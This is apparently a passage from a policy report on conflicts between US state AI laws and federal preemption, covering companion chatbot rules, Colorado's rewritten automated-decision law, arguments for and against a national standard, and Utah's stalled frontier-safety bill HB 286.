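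State chatbot laws come closest to conflicting over how to handle suicidal users. Oregon requires the company to use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot provides "additional intervention" when someone remains at risk after a referral. Illinois forbids AI to deliver therapy in place of a licensed professional. A chatbot that counseled a suicidal person at length might satisfy Oregon's law but look like an unlicensed therapist in Illinois. Oregon leaves the design to the company, though, so the chatbot could instead repeat the hotline number, urge the user to call and offer to connect them with a person. A company that wanted its chatbot to do more might have to turn the feature off in Illinois. Colorado could raise the same issue because it passed a separate law, HB 1195, that restricts AI in mental health therapy.

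The reports also take more work than it appears from the table. California's report can contain only the items that SB 243 lists, so the company can't safely send one combined report to every state. It can reuse much of the data, since California and Oregon both require the number of crisis referrals and a description of the protocol.

Age estimation in Colorado could also create duties elsewhere. If the company runs the same estimator on all its users and flags an Oregon user as probably fifteen, it has reason to believe that the user is a minor, so Oregon's limits on romance, rewards and guilt apply. California's duties apply only if the company has actual knowledge that a user is a minor, and it is unclear whether a court would treat an estimate as actual knowledge. The company could avoid the question by giving every likely minor the strictest protections.

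### Age checks and privacy

The industry's strongest claim of a direct conflict concerns age verification. At a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA chief executive Matt Schruers pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the personal information they might need to do so. The article doesn't identify any of these laws.

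Neither SB 243 nor SB 1546 requires a company to check anyone's age. Both keep personal information that identifies users out of the annual reports, but that restriction doesn't affect what a company collects.

Colorado's chatbot law requires companies to estimate each user's age or age range and to protect minors' privacy and data, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), an official analysis of the enacted law. These duties are in tension because better estimates may require more data, but a company could comply with both. The law accepts commercially reasonable methods of estimation, which needn't involve an identity document. A company could infer an age range from information it already holds, keep the result, and delete anything it collected only for the estimate. The drawback is that it would have less evidence if someone later accused it of misjudging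 a child's age.

Michigan's SB 760, which the state senate passed in April 2026, would require chatbot providers to carry out actual verification. Even if it became law, it would conflict with another law only if that law protected the same users and barred the company from collecting or keeping the information that verification requires. Schruers was speaking of online safety laws in general, and two laws that conflict in this way may exist for social media or other services. The chatbot statutes in the five-state example create a tension between two goals and require some extra engineering work, but they do not contradict each other.

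### How Colorado rewrote its AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about someone. It required developers and deployers to avoid algorithmic discrimination and set rules for risk management, impact assessments, consumer disclosures and reports to the attorney general. Technology companies objected to its scope and questioned whether they could comply. Many in the industry worried that it would drive companies out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026).

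The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but at a special session in August 2025 legislators postponed it to June 30, 2026. The governor's office then led a working group of legislators, businesses, consumers and school districts that drafted a replacement in March 2026. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser also said he would not enforce it over the summer (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026).

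Colorado passed the replacement, SB 26-189, in two weeks after two years of argument. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that legislators introduced the bill on May 1 and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14. The House passed it 57 to 6, and the Senate then approved the final version 34 to 1. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The new law covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the most significant change is that the law replaces duties of care, risk assessments and notices to the attorney general with notices to consumers and limited consumer rights.

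| | Developer's duties under the Colorado rewrite |
|---|---|
| Removed | The duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination; formal governance requirements; reports to the attorney general |
| Kept | Documentation for deployers; enforcement of these duties by the attorney general alone |
| Added | Direct notice to deployers of material updates; a rule dividing liability for discrimination by fault; a ban on some indemnity clauses |

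The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the developer's documentation to describe intended uses, known harmful uses and limitations, the categories of training data as far as the developer knows them, and how a deployer should monitor the system and have people review its output. The developer must keep records for three years. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, he must normally give the developer 60 days to fix it before suing, though this grace period expires in 2030.

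Most of the consumer's rights are against the deployer, such as a bank or employer. The deployer must give notice that it uses the technology, and a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against the consumer, the deployer must explain the software's role in plain language within 30 days. The consumer can ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and may not simply default to its output.

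The new law's duties are narrower than the old law's, but its coverage may be wider. Goodwin notes that it reaches a broader range of technology, and its threshold is lower. Some common uses fall outside it, including advertising, search and fraud prevention. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year of enforcement, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

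### Differences from California and Texas

California regulates automated decisions under its consumer privacy law. Businesses must follow the rules from January 1, 2027, the day Colorado's law takes effect. According to Wilson Sonsini, the rules apply when software substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision. Businesses must tell consumers before using such software, let them opt out, and give them access to information about its use.

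An employer that uses a model to rank job applicants could therefore face different rules in California and Colorado. If a recruiter reads the ranking, weighs it against other evidence and makes a real choice, the tool may fall outside California's rules. Colorado's rules still cover it if the ranking has more than a trivial effect on who gets the job. If the software rejects applicants by itself, both states' rules apply, but California lets applicants opt out beforehand, while Colorado lets them ask for human review afterward. California also covers work by independent contractors, whereas Colorado's employment provision covers only jobs that could create an employer-employee relationship.

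Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since January 1, 2026, mostly regulates intent. It prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, including unlawful discrimination and encouraging self-harm. It does not give customers of private businesses a general right to be notified of automated decisions, opt out of them or have a human review them. Meeting Colorado's notice requirements does little to help an employer comply with the Texas law, but the two laws don't conflict.

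State laws differ more in this field than on frontier safety, where they at least cover nearly the same companies. For chatbots and automated decisions, the states disagree about which products to regulate, so a company has to analyze each feature separately for each state. The frontier laws can also accept equivalent federal rules, while SB 243 expressly adds its duties to those under any other law. Colorado's ADMT law is more accommodating for lenders, since it accepts a federally required credit notice that also contains the information Colorado requires.

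### How deployers' duties reach developers

Suppose a model developer licenses its model to a software company for use in a hiring tool, and an employer in Colorado uses the tool to reject an applicant. Under SB 26-189, the employer is the deployer and the software company is a developer. The model developer is also a developer if the contract provides for this use of its model. If the applicant asks, the employer must disclose the tool's name, version and developer and the kinds of personal data the tool used, to the extent the developer has given the employer this information. The employer therefore depends on the software company's documentation, which may depend on the model developer's.

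A model developer can avoid these duties fairly easily. Colorado excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use. If an employer ignored the policy and configured the chatbot to rank applicants, the law could then cover it. The developer still wouldn't have to provide documentation for a use it had never marketed or agreed to, and SB 26-189 would shield it from liability for the resulting discrimination. A component supplier is also exempt if it doesn't know that a customer has built the component into a covered system.

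Developers that do sell their models for such decisions face more legal risk, because Colorado's new act divides fault between developer and deployer when an applicant sues under the state's existing discrimination laws. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, although both may buy insurance. Holland & Knight (2026) advises businesses to review their AI vendor contracts immediately. Goodwin expects the liability rules to push companies toward safeguards similar to those the 2024 law required. If so, developers would still do some of the work that the legislature removed from the statute. No company has yet tested that prediction in court under the new law.

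Chatbot laws also affect developers through contracts, but the parties have more room to negotiate. If a startup builds a companion app on another company's model and offers it in Oregon, the startup is the operator that users can sue. Baker Botts (2026) suggests that businesses check who would pay if a chatbot failed to detect a user at risk, and whether their insurance covers such claims. The startup may ask the model's developer to promise a certain level of detection or compensation for losses from failures. Colorado's ban on indemnities doesn't apply to these promises, so a large developer with more bargaining power may be able to refuse and leave the startup with the risk.

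## The case for a single national rulebook

A developer can comply with almost all existing state AI laws at once, so the case for a national rulebook can't rest mainly on contradictions between them. The rulebook's supporters object more to having many lawmakers than to any one law. Engine considers inconsistency, rather than any particular rule, the central problem for startups. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, said that preemption "for its own sake" isn't the goal and that the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach".

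### What the White House asked for

In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 20, 2026, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under this proposal, states could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". They also could not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, their zoning power over data centers, and control over their own use of AI.

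The ban on regulating development would probably end the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which impose duties on companies because they train models. The limit on burdening lawful uses could threaten Colorado's law on automated decisions, because an employer who uses software to reject an applicant owes an explanation that it generally would not owe otherwise.

In return, Congress would create some federal duties, mostly to protect children. AI services that minors are likely to use would need age assurance, such as a parent's statement, and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The framework contains no comparable duties on catastrophic risk. It calls only for national security agencies to have the expertise to understand frontier models and to plan for their dangers, partly by consulting developers. It also opposes any new federal body to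 write AI rules.

The framework makes recommendations but contains no legislative text. Engine's *Digesting Trump's AI wishlist for Congress* found that the framework echoed many startup priorities, though Engine later complained that it tied simple AI questions to contentious ones about children's safety online. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

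Supporters of a national rulebook make four main arguments.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One product | Developers train a model once and offer it in every state. They can't afford to train one per state. | Each further state law adds cost without a separate local product to regulate, so one legislature should write the rules. |
| Strictest state | Developers can't afford to leave a large state, and often find it easiest to follow its rules everywhere. People elsewhere didn't elect its legislature. | Congress, which the whole country elects, should decide. |
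| Fixed costs | Understanding a law takes about as much legal work at a small company as at a large one. Each differing law adds more of it. | A patchwork favors large companies, and a single rulebook would help small ones compete. |
| National stakes | An AI catastrophe could cross state lines, and competition with China affects the whole country. | The federal government should set the policy. |

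### One model for fifty states

Legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2025), in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, defends the first argument by contrasting AI with pork. California bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions, and the Supreme Court upheld that ban in 2023 even though most of the farms are in other states. Frazier notes that a farmer could raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else. AI companies do not train a separate model for each state, because a training run can cost millions or even billions of dollars. A state that changes how a company trains its model therefore changes the model for the whole country.

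This argument is convincing about training, but training is only part of the product. A developer can vary a chatbot's reminders, content filters and age settings by the user's location without retraining the model. CCIA itself predicts that developers will have to "program distinct properties by state". That is expensive, but CCIA assumes they can do it. The frontier laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, and leave training methods up to them. And a state that regulates a chatbot is protecting its own residents, even if people in every other state use the same one.

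The International Center for Law & Economics, a research center that favors light regulation, replies in *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* that some state laws on the use of AI are in practice laws on models, because developers can comply only by changing how they build their systems. Oregon's limits on emotional dependence might be an example, if developers found that filters and instructions weren't enough. If Engine describes Tennessee's law correctly, it would be a clearer example, because it applies directly to training.

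How much the reply helps depends on how many such laws exist. ICLE also concludes that the laws states are enacting don't support fears that preemption would wipe out most state AI law. If ICLE is right, a ban limited to state rules on development would leave most state AI laws in force, along with most of the patchwork. Frazier accepts this. His proposed federal law would bar states without a waiver from regulating the training and general distribution of models for three years, but would let all states regulate how schools, police, hospitals and employers use AI.

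### Rules from someone else's legislature

More than 40 groups, including CCIA and many free-market organizations, signed Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). They warn that a few states could set "de facto national standards" and that this "undermines democratic accountability". Frazier argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the size of a state's economy should not affect its power over Americans who live elsewhere.

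Democrats have made this complaint too. *Preemption, Explained*, from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and campaigns for preemption, quotes the Biden administration's Justice Department, which objected in the pork case that such laws would make the industry conform to whichever powerful state was "the greatest outlier". OpenAI treats the same effect as an advantage. According to Engine, the company backed the Illinois frontier bill as a form of "reverse federalism", in which rules from a handful of big states become the norm for the whole market.

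But the strictest state doesn't always set the national rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that no outlier state was about to set it for AI as a whole. It noted that other states had declined to copy Colorado's sweeping law and that Colorado's own leaders were considering changes. Colorado replaced the law the following May. Illinois then adopted mandatory audits, which go further than any other state's frontier law. However, an audit of a company's paperwork and controls needn't change the product that people in other states use.

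The argument applies equally to cars and privacy, which Congress has handled differently. The Clean Air Act generally stops states from setting emissions standards for new cars, but it lets California apply for a waiver to set stricter ones, which other states may copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. This compromise is still contested. Congress voted in 2025 to cancel several of California's waivers, and California sued. On consumer privacy, Congress has passed no comprehensive law and has left state laws in place. In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer cites aviation, railroads, and food and drug safety as fields where Congress did override state rules. Spillover between states gives Congress a reason to consider acting, but it doesn't show whether Congress should choose a ceiling, a floor or a compromise like the one for cars.

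In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) uses the democratic argument against preemption. If Congress preempts state law, he says, companies can still lobby Washington, but people's state representatives can no longer do anything for them. Supporters of preemption can reply that Californians have a vote in choosing Congress, while Ohioans have none in choosing California's legislature. This difference makes a federal law that sets actual rules easier to defend than one that only forbids state rules. Under a bare moratorium, Californians would lose the law their legislature passed, with no federal rules to replace it.

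### Legal costs and small firms

ICLE's Kristian Stout (2025), in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, argues that compliance costs are largely fixed, so a startup needs roughly the same legal analysis as a large corporation. If that analysis cost $100,000, it would equal 10% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $1 million and 0.01% for one that brings in $1 billion. Perault (2025), writing for a16z in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, makes the same case. A large platform may have hundreds of lawyers, while some startups have no full-time lawyer and must take engineers off the product to deal with a new law. Garmin, which makes fitness devices, has an entire compliance team for privacy and AI, according to a Kansas City trade group's chief executive in S&P Global's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025), but not every company can afford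 one.

Stout overstates the costs of operating in several states when he calls them "multiplicative". He reasons that a company must meet the most restrictive requirement in any state. But if meeting the strictest rule satisfies the others, the cost of compliance grows more slowly than the number of laws. The cost of reading all the laws still grows, and it is the part of compliance that burdens small firms most.

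The size thresholds in the frontier laws largely answer the argument. A startup that has never trained a frontier model has no duties under these laws, and the heaviest duties fall only on large frontier developers. Engine replies that the laws still affect startups that build on the largest models. ICLE's *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* adds that a shortage of auditors could delay developers of every size. ICLE was writing about an early version of New York's RAISE Act, and the act no longer requires audits. Illinois requires them, but once a year rather than before each release. A large developer could pass on some of its costs in higher prices, but Engine doesn't estimate how much. The cost of a few reports and one audit would be small when spread over all its customers.

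The argument is much stronger for chatbot and content laws, because the thresholds generally don't shield small companies from them. The companion chatbot laws in California and Oregon apply to small operators, and California's training-data law can apply to a startup that fine-tunes an open model. California's law on marking AI-generated media is an exception, because it applies only at one million monthly users or more. Engine says that Georgia's SB 540 covers chatbots embedded in other platforms, with no exemption, and that Tennessee's law lets individuals sue for $150,000 in damages. One such lawsuit could ruin a startup, while a large company would have insurance to protect it.

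States could instead exempt small companies. Colorado's 2024 law did so in part, exempting businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments. Exemptions work less well for chatbots, because a teenager who talks about suicide needs the same response from a small company's product as from a large one's. If Congress made the duties strong enough, a single federal set of duties for chatbots would save small firms some legal work without reducing protection for their users.

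The groups making this argument also have their own interests. CCIA says fragmentation hurts small businesses, but it lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes. Preemption would save those companies money too.

### Catastrophic risk and China

Some people and groups on both sides of the preemption debate see catastrophic risk as a national matter. Stout thinks existential risks belong with Congress because they involve the whole economy, national security and foreign policy. The Carnegie Endowment, which doubts the need for universal preemption, agrees that the case for federal rules is strongest for model development, where the federal government is building unique expertise. In November 2026, the National Governors Association said the federal government should oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's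 *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

They disagree about what should happen until Congress acts. Texas state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, dislikes a patchwork and would welcome strong federal legislation, but she says in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that "until that exists," states must keep the ability to pass laws. The coalition answers that temporary preemption would give Congress time to design a national framework while existing laws still applied. But a time limit doesn't oblige Congress to pass a framework, and years of delay matter when a risk could kill many people. Utah representative Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, objected to a three-year clause in a federal bill, arguing that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

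Some supporters of a single rulebook also argue that it would help the United States compete with China. Perault observes that Texas and California didn't set American policy in the space race, and warns that if state rules slow American developers, users will turn to Chinese products such as DeepSeek's models. CCIA also cites the race with China, and estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, an essay on the New York State Senate's website, objects that China has far more national AI regulation than the United States and caught up anyway.

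Supporters of one rulebook can reply that China's rules are national, so its companies don't face fifty sets of them. This is a fair answer if the complaint is about fragmentation, but it doesn't support the claim that any regulation will make the US lose the AI race with China.

### Federal duties or few duties

Some people who want to preempt state laws would put federal duties in their place, and others want few AI-specific duties at any level. Engine and a16z belong to the first group. Engine asks Congress for consistent consumer protections and obligations for companies. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would require developers of the more powerful base models to disclose who built a model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and terms. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services, and providers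 would need a protocol for users who mention suicide. A federal office would test models for dangerous capabilities.

Much of this resembles the basic transparency reports in the frontier laws and California's chatbot law. But a16z's plan does not require developers to write a safety framework, report incidents to the government or hire an auditor. Replacing the state laws with it would make the rules more uniform and less demanding.

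Stout belongs to the second group. He supported the 2025 moratorium as "regulatory forbearance". He argued that existing law on fraud, discrimination and defective products already covers most harms, and that Congress would write better rules once it knew more. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, the advocacy arm of a political action committee, wants preemption without new federal consumer protections for AI, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. He would let companies move fast and leave the courts to handle problems afterward. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* also calls for a "light-touch" federal policy.

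Congress did something similar in the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which cut federal control of fares and routes and barred states from filling the gap, according to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. But the act covered only "rates, routes, or services", while the 2025 moratorium would have covered nearly all state regulation of AI systems. Stout prefers the example of a 2004 law that restricted new federal safety rules for commercial spaceflight. That restriction concerned the protection of crew and passengers, who chose to board, whereas the frontier laws mainly protect people who have no say in whether a company trains a dangerous model.

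A call for "one national standard" can therefore mean either position. Appellate lawyer Allon Kedem explained to a16z that Congress can preempt state transparency rules without passing a federal one. The arguments about a single product and the strictest state support having one rule-maker, but they don't establish how strict its rules should be. Anyone who wants few duties needs another premise, such as Stout's claim that existing law is good enough. That claim is plausible for fraud or biased hiring, where a court can order compensation for the victim, but much less plausible for an event that kills dozens of people or causes more damage than the developer could pay for.

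CCIA's position is less clear. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA warned of fragmentation when it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5. When the White House published its framework, Schruers praised its urgency but added that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" might lead to lawsuits. At the December panel, he suggested that auditors could use standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization once lawmakers had defined what an audit should measure. He seems willing to accept some federal duties, but he has not said whether CCIA would support a national law as strict as Illinois's.

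## The case for leaving states free to legislate

Most opponents of preemption also want Congress to regulate AI. On June 16, 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose a three-year ban on certain state AI laws. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to Senator Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The ban was part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released earlier that month, before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The signers offered to work with Congress on a national policy but asked it not to override state laws. More than 130 organizations also wrote to Congress about the draft, urging it to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it," according to the Consumer Federation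 of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026).

Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, took a similar position at the December panel that Keith covered. He said Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. It could then leave any direct conflicts to the courts, which already set aside state laws that contradict federal ones.

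### The gap before a federal law

Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, companion chatbots or automated decisions. If it voided state laws on these subjects now, it would remove the duties they impose without replacing them. Maryland governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, formed a bipartisan governors' group on AI in October 2026, saying that without federal leadership "the governors cannot just sit on our hands" (CBS News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*).

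The 203 lawmakers made the same complaint about the June draft, saying it would override state laws on AI development without a federal framework to replace them. Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) describes the draft as creating such a framework. But a framework would replace those laws only if it covered the same subjects.

The best objection is Stout's point that existing law already covers most harms. But lawsuits under that law mostly come after someone has been hurt. General consumer law doesn't require a developer to publish a safety framework or to report a model's escape from its control before the model has done any damage.

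The gap would matter less if Congress were about to act. Obernolte said on November 22 that Congress could pass a bipartisan measure before the end of the year, but nine days later neither Butler nor Utah's Doug Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year. CCIA's Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

### Correcting mistakes

Defenders of state authority also argue that states can fix a bad law faster than Congress can. Colorado and New York both rewrote major AI laws before the original versions took effect. State lawmakers have moved from broad bills to narrower ones after vetoes and other defeats, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). AI rules go out of date quickly. Moore told CBS News that parts of the AI order he signed in 2024 are "antiquated now".

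Frazier doubts that states will usually fix or repeal their flawed laws. He writes that laws are "hard to kill" unless they include an expiration date. He praises California's SB 53 for requiring regular reviews of its definitions but calls it an outlier.

Colorado shows that a state can change its AI law quickly, but the change may reflect pressure as much as learning. Legislators replaced the law while xAI and the U.S. Justice Department were suing over it. Industry saw the new version as a correction, but EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast.

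The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress has often responded rapidly when states regulated an industry too aggressively. This undercuts the claim that only states can correct mistakes, but it also weakens the case for preempting states in advance, because Congress has less need to stop every state beforehand if it can step in after one goes too far.

### What state trials can teach

Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy". He argues that they can try different rules and give Congress working examples to build on. A failed rule in one state would also do less damage than a failed national one.

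Frazier replies that most of these laws aren't experiments. A real experiment tests a hypothesis by collecting and analyzing data, and ideally someone repeats it. A state that passes a law and never measures the results learns little from it.

Even careful measurement might not show whether frontier laws work. Suppose every large developer adopts a safety framework nationwide because California requires one. A researcher who compared harm from AI in California and Ohio would be comparing the same models under the same precautions, so any difference would have some other cause. Comparing harm before and after the law would be little better, because the models change so fast. Catastrophes are also rare, so a few years without one would prove very little.

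States can still learn whether a rule is practical. Illinois will find out from 2028 whether enough qualified auditors exist, what they charge and whether the public learns anything useful from their reports. Congress could use those answers even though Illinois has no comparison group.

Chatbot laws are better suited to real trials because a company can vary its product by location. Researchers could compare how long teenagers keep talking to a chatbot in states that require break reminders and in states that don't, provided the company shows the reminders only where they are required and someone collects the same data in both groups of states. California and Oregon require reports that include counts of crisis referrals, but a state without a reporting law provides no baseline.

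Frazier wants state AI laws to have clear objectives, measurable outcomes, open data and expiration dates. He would let the federal government tie funding to these conditions and have its National Institute of Standards and Technology collect the results. States could adopt most of this themselves. He agrees that states should write laws on the use of AI, so his objection there is a reason to write better ones. The lack of a comparison group is a much more serious problem for laws that change how developers train models.

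### Long-standing state work

States license doctors and therapists, police unfair business practices and protect children, and many of their AI laws extend this work to new products. In December 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures and four other state and local groups defended state laws on children, workers and mental health in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025). A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general has also opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

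Utah governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, objects less to a company developing a model to compete with China, but says he will get involved "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state" (KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026)).

This tradition supports state rules on chatbots and therapy better than it supports rules on frontier models. No state has long experience of judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and states may not pay for that expertise. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026) estimated the ongoing cost of Utah's proposed frontier law at $105,000 a year, which might not pay for even one specialist.

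States can reply that developers would do most of the work under these laws, and that New York and Illinois charge developers for the cost of regulation. Those charges help with funding, but states would still compete with AI companies for the same few experts. Townhall goes further and mocks the governors for seeking a role in regulating AI even though they admit that government doesn't understand it well enough, but that criticism applies to Congress too.

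### Utah's HB 286

Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The January 28 version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), used nearly the same thresholds as the other frontier laws. It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety plan, publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model, and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Penalties would have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

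Much of this would have duplicated California's law, but HB 286 added child safety requirements. A large frontier developer would have needed a separate child protection plan if it ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors were likely to use. It would also have had to report cases in which the chatbot treated a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing injury or severe emotional distress if a human had done it. Fiefia was responding to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family is suing OpenAI and says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

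The bill also treated the theft of a frontier model's weights as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, which California, New York and Illinois don't do.

A House committee approved the bill unanimously, according to News From The States, but by early February it had stalled in the House. Around the same time, White House officials began urging Fiefia to drop it. A source told Axios that the officials offered no changes that would make it acceptable (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). On February 12, the White House sent a one-sentence memo to the Republican majority leader of Utah's senate. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda", without giving a reason. The bill's Senate sponsor, Republican Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he didn't explain them.

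Days after the memo, the House's Republican majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, and it never got a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Utah PTA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) also records the bill's final status as filed in the House, though Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says it died in the state senate.

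Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, blamed the memo for creating "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)). But the bill had stalled before the memo arrived, so the memo can't be the whole explanation. Some of Utah's leading AI policy experts also worried that Fiefia's proposals might stifle progress, according to KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* (2026). Still, White House officials were already lobbying Fiefia privately when the bill stalled, so their opposition probably mattered a great deal. Other AI bills in Utah, on companion chatbots and deepfakes, kept advancing.

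The dispute angered some of Trump's allies because his December 2025 executive order had exempted child safety laws from the preemption it proposed. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of breaking a compromise with Republican states. More than 50 Republican state lawmakers told Trump in a letter that state AI laws were "fully consistent with conservative principles".

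On June 23, Fiefia beat sitting state senator Dan McCay in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. White House opposition to his best-known bill clearly didn't turn most Republican primary voters against him, but the result alone can't show how many of them were thinking about AI. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session, and Utah lawmakers are considering adding mandatory audits.

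### How far a narrow clause could reach

The 203 lawmakers, including Fiefia, also warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize" a preemption clause in court against laws that Congress had not meant to remove. The June draft targeted state laws on AI development. The signers believed these could include laws on models trained on copyrighted works or child abuse material, and laws against building AI that discriminates against workers or homebuyers.

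Texas's ban on developing AI that encourages self-harm shows how this could happen. It is meant to protect users, but because it regulates "development", a company could argue that a federal ban on state rules about AI development overrides it. Law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat said a law based on the White House framework "could knock out parts of Texas's AI code", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Companies could also use ICLE's argument that some laws on use in effect regulate models.

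Courts have read preemption clauses broadly before. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the Airline Deregulation Act stopped states from using their general consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements.

Supporters of preemption can answer that Congress should draft more carefully. The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause covers only risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and a savings clause protects state rules for minors. Drafting like this would remove much of the danger, but HB 286 would still have been a difficult case for a court. Its child protection plan is a rule for minors, yet it works by making developers disclose risks and report incidents. A judge would have had to decide which clause applied, and the developer might not have known for years whether it had to comply.

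### Governors of both parties

The National Governors Association published its principles for AI on November 22, 2026. Two Democrats, Moore and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and two Republicans, Cox and Mike Braun of Indiana, lead the council that developed them, according to the association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026).

The governors want Washington to handle national risks and states to regulate the use of AI, and they also want independent safety reviews of advanced models and mandatory reports of serious incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Humans must stay in control'*). They accept part of the industry's complaint, saying that federal and state rules should avoid duplication and conflict and shouldn't favor large companies. Cox conceded in 2025 that "a hodgepodge" of state laws would make the country fall behind, but he opposed a moratorium that would override Utah's approach (KSL,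 *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*).

Preemption divides both parties. Republican senator Marsha Blackburn helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, and the Illinois audit law passed with nearly unanimous support. On the other side, Trahan, a Democrat, co-wrote the draft that the 203 lawmakers opposed. Officials' positions often seem to depend more on whether they work in a state capital or Washington than on their party.

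The governors divide authority between developing AI and using it, nearly as the White House does. The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress rarely preempts an entire policy area, so this kind of division is historically common. But the governors want federal safety duties that the White House framework lacks, and they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws. They will judge any preemption attempt against their association's standing principles of federalism.

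Applied strictly, their division would make the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois a federal matter. Fiefia's position has the same problem. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, yet half of HB 286 dealt with those risks. His views are consistent if state frontier laws only fill in until Congress passes its own, but then he has less reason to defend them once it does.

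## The case for a federal law built on the state laws, and the bills that attempt it

If state frontier laws are only meant to apply until Congress acts, Congress could enact their common requirements as federal law. People who hold this middle view agree with the industry that having several legislatures write rules for the same model is a problem, and with the states that Congress shouldn't remove duties without replacing them. They would replace the state frontier laws with a federal law that requires at least as much of developers, and leave states to regulate chatbots, AI-generated media and automated decisions.

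### A common core

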